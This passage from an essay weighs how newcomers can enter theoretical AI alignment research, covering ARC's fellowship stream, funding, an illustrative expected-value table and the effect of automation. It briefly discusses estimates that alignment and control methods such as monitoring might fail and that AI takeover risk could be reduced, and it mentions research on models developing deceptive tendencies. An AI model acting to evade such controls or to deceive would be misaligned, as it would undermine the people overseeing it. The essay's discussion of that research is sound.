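All five of ARC's permanent researchers, including Christiano, offered to mentor fellows in its autumn 2026 stream. At one or two fellows each, they would provide five to ten places, which would be a lot for an organisation of ARC's size. The single empirical mentor with the online exploration phase planned to offer about as many places in person.

ARC asks for a strong undergraduate background in mathematics, physics or computer science, which MATS sets at the level of a top-20 university. Machine learning experience is optional. Fellows must also be good at explaining technical subjects and potentially interested in joining ARC full-time by September 2027, so ARC evidently uses the stream to recruit.

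Each fellow meets weekly with a mentor and also spends roughly a quarter of the time working with other researchers or learning about their projects. Most fellows take on several projects, and some have more than one mentor. Sharing fellows spreads the work of supervision, which is easier when everyone in the group works on the same agenda. In a typical project, a fellow devises an estimation algorithm or finds a counterexample to someone else's. A few projects involve programming an algorithm to check how well it performs.

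ARC relaxed its requirements during 2026. For the summer stream, it considered it essential that applicants could do productive research without formal problem statements because, according to MATS, ARC's researchers spend much of their time looking for the right formalisation or working towards a goal that is not yet precise. By autumn, ARC only preferred this ability, and it had widened the required background from mathematics to include physics and computer science. The change is what one would expect if ARC had more well-defined problems to hand out, though it may simply have wanted more applicants.

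One of the summer mentors, George Robinson, had already left ARC and was hoping to lead a group in London working on the same agenda. If he succeeds, more newcomers could work on ARC's research without ARC growing.

### From a place to a job

A fellowship gives newcomers a mentor for a few months, after which many have to look for work. After the winter 2023–24 programme, MATS asked mentors what their fellows could achieve within a year. The mentors thought 77 per cent of those they assessed could produce a paper for a top conference, but only 41 per cent could get a job offer from an AI safety team.

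MATS's later results look better. It reports 631 alumni and says that 75 per cent of those who finished before 2026 now work in AI safety or security. It gives no breakdown by track, so the figure doesn't show whether theory fellows have more trouble finding work than empirical ones. The figure may also be too high if it relies on the alumni survey, which MATS (2026) warns is voluntary and attracts more successful alumni.

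Some employers told Teichman that three months is often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. This problem is probably worse for theory groups than for most, because their results take longer to appear. About 80 per cent of MATS fellows who apply for a 6-to-12-month extension receive it, and the extra months may matter more to a theorist than the original place in the programme.

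## What follows for newcomers, funders and training programmes

### The price of trying

In 2022, Leong estimated in *Challenges with Breaking into MIRI-Style Research* that the most likely way into the field was to live on savings for 3 to 12 months while doing work good enough to win a grant. Three months might be enough for people who had already done much of the reading and made substantial progress in their spare time, but even they would probably need another month or two to secure funding. Anyone who failed would have gained no skills or credibility that helped elsewhere. Leong suspected that these difficulties kept many people out and made others start late.

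The savings estimate now looks too pessimistic for people who are already strong in mathematics. MATS, which includes ARC's stream, pays its fellows a stipend and covers their housing, meals and travel. Iliad, an umbrella organisation for applied mathematics in AI alignment, runs a fully funded 11-week research fellowship with mentors. It also teaches introductory courses. For the three-week course in August 2026, it offered $5,000 towards travel and housing and selected applicants on their estimated mathematical strength. In agent foundations, a small research group called Dovetail has a grant from the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency for a ten-week fellowship in graduate-level mathematics, open only to UK residents.

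None of this helps much with the years of study that come first. Someone who needs another year of mathematics to be a plausible applicant still has to pay for that year, and Leong's estimate may be about right for them.

Failure probably does less harm to a newcomer's career than it once did, at least at ARC, where visitors work on statistics and estimation algorithms that other employers recognise. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a grantmaker at the foundation Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), describes two relevant careers. Gabriel Wu worked with ARC and later joined OpenAI's alignment staff. Neel Nanda did a theory internship that he describes as useless in terms of impact, then tried empirical work and found a speciality that suited him. The grantmaker chose people who had done well, so these cases show only that a spell in theory need not end a career.

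Leong also complained that theorists had nowhere to submit papers. The new Alignment Journal pays its reviewers and publishes a summary of the review with each paper, and its senior editors include the theorist Vanessa Kosoy. It is too early to know whether university hiring committees would give its papers any weight.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who spent about a decade on what he considers the core of the alignment problem, expects others who work on it to have less money, fewer jobs and fewer mentors than other safety researchers. In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, he advises them to sacrifice no more than they must. He says they can do some work whose value is easier for outsiders to see, and should keep the option to turn back wherever possible. He accepts that some people will decide the sacrifices are too great, but objects to taking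 a loosely related job and then pretending that it addresses the hard problem.

He also recommends an exercise that doesn't need a mentor. The newcomer invents a complete proposal for a safe and useful AI system, works out the fundamental reason it fails, and repeats this five or ten times as often as seems natural. Complete proposals are better practice than components, because a component can look sound while the real difficulty lies in a part nobody is examining. Benson-Tilsen wrote the advice in a day, offers no evidence for it, and doesn't know how well his own mentoring worked.

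### Two paths in numbers

Suppose a graduate who is good but not exceptional at mathematics is choosing between two plans. One is to spend a year preparing for theory groups and apply nowhere else. The other is to do an empirical fellowship first, then six months of theory with a fixed date for stopping. Someone who has just finished a doctorate in mathematics faces the same choice.

The expected value of a plan is the chance of getting a theory post times the value of a career in theory, plus the chance of not getting one times the value of the fallback. The numbers below are invented, and the values are points for how much good the person's career does.

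| | Graduate, theory only | Graduate, staged | Doctorate, theory only | Doctorate, staged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a theory post | 10% | 6% | 30% | 20% |
| Value of a theory career | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Value of the fallback | 30 | 60 | 55 | 60 |
| Expected value | 47 | 68.4 | 98.5 | 88 |

The graduate does better on the staged path, even though a theory career is worth more than three times the fallback. Going straight for theory would be better for the graduate only if a theory career were worth more than 735 points. The mathematician can return to a good job either way, so going straight for theory is better for them if a theory career is worth more than 95 points.

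Now suppose theory groups halve their intake and the graduate's chances fall to 5 and 3 per cent. The two plans are then worth 38.5 and 64.2 points. A theory career is still worth 200, because the shortage of places changes only the graduate's odds of getting in. Advisers who say "there are no jobs in theory, so don't bother" confuse the value of a theory career with the odds of getting one.

Whether theory is worth trying does depend on the value of the work. If the graduate could reach 63 points by staying in empirical work and saving the six months, the staged path is better when a theory career is worth 200 points (68.4) but slightly worse when it is worth 100 (62.4). Someone who agrees with Cotra about most theoretical research should probably skip the trial, unless it is at ARC.

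The table assumes that the staged path lowers the chance of a theory post, because the person starts later and may move to other work. But a first stage such as a mathematics degree could raise that chance. The staged path is then the better choice for anyone who values a theory career above the fallback.

A newcomer should set a stopping date before trying theory research, because the work gives so little feedback that it is easy to mistake persistence for progress. Six months is too short to expect a solved problem, so a reasonable test at that point is whether an experienced theorist who has read the work wants to keep supervising it.

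How long the first stage should last depends on how soon the research is needed. In *Paul Christiano*, Dwarkesh Patel's interview of November 2026, Christiano puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development does not slow down. If that happened, a four-year doctorate begun now would finish too late to be useful. This favours starting with a fellowship of a few months, and it strengthens the case for applying to theory groups immediately for people who already know the mathematics.

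### Should training follow the vacancies?

A training programme could send people where supervisors can use them. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, on Anthropic's alignment blog, that they have far more exciting research directions than researchers. No theory programme comes close to the figures for Anthropic's own fellowship, which has put more than 200 people through since early 2025, over 65 per cent of whom have published work from it.

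*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* argues for training in general on the grounds that a researcher who brings one equally talented friend into the field for life nearly doubles their own impact. In a 2023 survey of 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or were likely to, 60 per cent listed a programme funded by the grantmaker's team among their four main career influences. The true figure is probably lower, because the team ran the survey itself and found some respondents through such programmes. The argument for training assumes that the friend finds useful work, which favours agendas with room for more people.

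Wentworth objects that this lets ease of entry decide what the field studies. In *The Field of AI Alignment* he compares the field to a drunk who loses his keys in the park but looks under a streetlight because he can see there. He adds a psychological explanation to the story of Alice and Bob. A newcomer he calls Carol studies eliciting latent knowledge and briefly wonders whether it could be solved without relying on accurate feedback from sensors. She sees nowhere to start, turns back to an easier version within seconds, and justifies the switch afterwards.

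Wentworth's argument is a fair warning about how programmes measure success. If programmes count papers and job offers within a year, empirical fellows will look better than theorists, even if the theorists' work matters more. Wentworth doesn't try to prove, however, that most of the field is looking in the wrong place.

He would recruit physicists and let them form a community mostly separate from the present field, rather than open more beginners' places in theory. He blames recruitment through effective altruism clubs at universities, which mostly attracts fairly typical science undergraduates, and thinks any progress on the hard problems takes roughly the ability and knowledge of a postdoctoral physicist. He has tried training people and concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study. On this view, programmes that select for advanced mathematics are right to be small and demanding.

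Benson-Tilsen thinks theorists who stick to neat mathematical questions are also choosing problems because they are easier to work on. In the comments on his advice, he apparently compares most agent foundations work to doing mathematics in ancient Greece when the task is to reach the moon. That work eventually leads to the calculus a moon mission needs, but only after a very long time. A funder who accepts Wentworth's argument therefore still has to decide which theory to fund.

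Christiano argues for theory without dismissing current work. When he returned to ARC, he estimated a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing methods of alignment and control break down before AI is broadly superhuman. Many of these methods try to influence how a model generalises from its training, and others monitor the model or restrict what it can do. He expects the methods within each group to fail together if they fail at all. Better detection of misalignment might not help, because people could find the problem and have no remedy. Even with thousands of people working on these methods, the field could lack an alternative if they fail.

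ARC's proposed backup is to estimate how often a model would fail catastrophically by analysing what it has learned. ARC says this could work even if nobody had ever seen the model fail. Christiano gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. He thinks explaining a network's behaviour will, more likely than not, turn out to be much harder than training the network. Including smaller benefits, he estimates that ARC's next few years of work could reduce the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20 per cent to 19.6 per cent.

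That would be a remarkable result for five researchers, but it is a guess by ARC's director in a post recruiting for ARC, and it describes what the whole organisation might achieve. A sixth researcher could add much less than the average of the first five, or just as much if the work divides as well as Winer thinks.

Empirical agendas, by contrast, seem to have plenty of room for more researchers, given the backlog of experiments that MATS heard about in 2024. A co-author of that interview study also argued that a team of five Iterators, an Amplifier and a Connector would get more done on interpretability than 30 Iterators. But that comparison is about the mix of people within one empirical agenda, so it doesn't tell a funder how many theorists the field needs.

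Programmes can reasonably give most places to empirical work, where supervisors have more for juniors to do, and keep a few for theory. Neither side's argument supports an even split between the two. Programmes should not cut the theory places merely because theory fellows publish less.

### Making room for more theorists

Some theory groups have plenty of money in 2026. In June, members of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and leaders of Timaeus, a research nonprofit, founded Resolution to pursue both theory and experiments. It aims for 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says the grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation. Of the $160 million, $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power Resolution needs.

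Hardly any of this growth is meant for beginners. Resolution does not currently plan to take on people who need substantial mentoring. It acknowledges that such people may have fewer opportunities as a result of its work, since it will compete for the experienced researchers whom other new groups need as founders. If those researchers stop mentoring when they join, a $160 million investment in theory could reduce the number of places for juniors. Resolution has asked for ideas for postdoc-style posts for younger researchers with their own agendas. Funders could pay for such posts alongside each of its research directors, who will have substantial control over hiring in their areas.

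Timaeus shows how a theory group can widen its intake without accepting novices. It works on singular learning theory, which uses geometry to study how neural networks learn. In spring 2026 it had about 20 people and was recruiting theorists who did not know the subject in depth. It wanted mathematically mature candidates, preferably with doctorates, and its staff had come from fields such as algebraic geometry and statistical physics. Timaeus also planned fellowships for tenured academics who would keep their university posts. Several of its people have since moved to Resolution, so the two groups' headcounts overlap.

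Academics can add capacity because they already supervise students. PIBBSS pairs researchers from other disciplines with alignment mentors. During its 2024 fellowship, Yevgeny Liokumovich, an assistant professor at the University of Toronto, extended part of singular learning theory, and he may go on to supervise doctoral students in AI safety. Training theorists this way is slow, but over a decade one academic who moves into the field could train more of them than a small nonprofit can.

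Government funding can support many such people at once. In *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes the first round of the Alignment Project, an international fund it set up in 2025. The fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, shortlisted 101 and supported 60, with £27 million available in total. In one project, economists at Yale and MIT are applying the theory of incentives and information to AI systems. In another, two Stanford researchers are developing a training method whose results are easier to predict. Not all 60 projects are theoretical, but the round supported far more research teams than ARC and MIRI could have hosted.

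UK AISI announced that another funding round would open in summer 2026, but *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely this year, although UK AISI expects to offer other academic grants. That makes it hard for a professor to promise a student four years of funding. The fund also offered grant holders an alignment expert to discuss ideas with, and some of UK AISI's experts have left for Resolution.

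Published problems require less effort per newcomer, because any number of people can read them. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* sets out dozens of questions, separates those with existing research from apparently new ones, and suggests what to read first. One is how to bound the rate at which a model forgets its safety constraints during further training. Another is how to design a version of debate that lets the system decline unsafe questions but still guarantees a limit on the resulting loss. A doctoral student could start on either without joining a theory group. Other questions, such as how likely language models are to develop deceptive tendencies, are much vaguer, and a supervisor would need to narrow them down. Benson-Tilsen rejects this approach, arguing that nobody can list the important problems because the field has not managed to state them.

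Prizes work well for problems that a computer can score, as in ARC's contest for better estimation algorithms. But entrants have to support themselves, and most win nothing. AI agents may also soon beat human entrants. Wen and colleagues built agents that proposed ideas and ran experiments on how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and the agents outperformed human researchers. Contests with automatic scoring suit such agents well, so ARC's contest may advance its research without bringing in any new theorists.

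AI assistants may take up time that senior researchers could otherwise spend supervising juniors. Timaeus reports that AI assistants now do so much of its calculation and coding that the main limit is checking and directing them, which it likens to supervising graduate students. ARC's researchers already use AI extensively, and Christiano hopes to hire an automation lead to build better tools and secure access to models.

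*What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) argues that the field should stop funding people mainly to carry out well-specified technical work and invest in those with good research judgement. Africa expected automation of well-defined theoretical work to lag 6 to 12 months behind empirical work, which would have kept human theorists useful for longer. That estimate now looks out of date. In March 2026 the best score he could cite on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, was 37.5 per cent. By September GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version, according to QbitAI. People may be needed for longer to turn vague worries into precise questions, work that Africa expected AI to do little more than double the speed of within 18 months.

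Junior theorists would therefore benefit from practising how to choose and state problems, the skill that also takes the most mentoring. Resolution notes that researchers acquire this judgement through long experience and intensive mentorship. A theory group that replaces its juniors with AI could get more done this year but have nobody to lead its research later, unless AI can lead it by then.

Theory-focused alignment groups have added junior places fastest through fellowships. After its summer and autumn 2026 cohorts, Iliad announced three more, all starting before the end of the year, and cited the number and quality of applicants. So more capable people wanted to do mathematical alignment research than there were places for, and at least one organisation was able to take more of them within months.

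It is much less clear what these fellows go on to do. Iliad's programmes are too new to have a long record. According to *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*, an earlier round of Dovetail's agent foundations fellowship mainly produced forum posts and a website, besides what the fellows learned. Its organiser turned down some applicants because their mathematics was too weak and others because they were too advanced for the organiser to help. A funder who wants to know whether theory can absorb more people should pay programmes to find out how many of their fellows are still doing theory two years later, and who supervises them.
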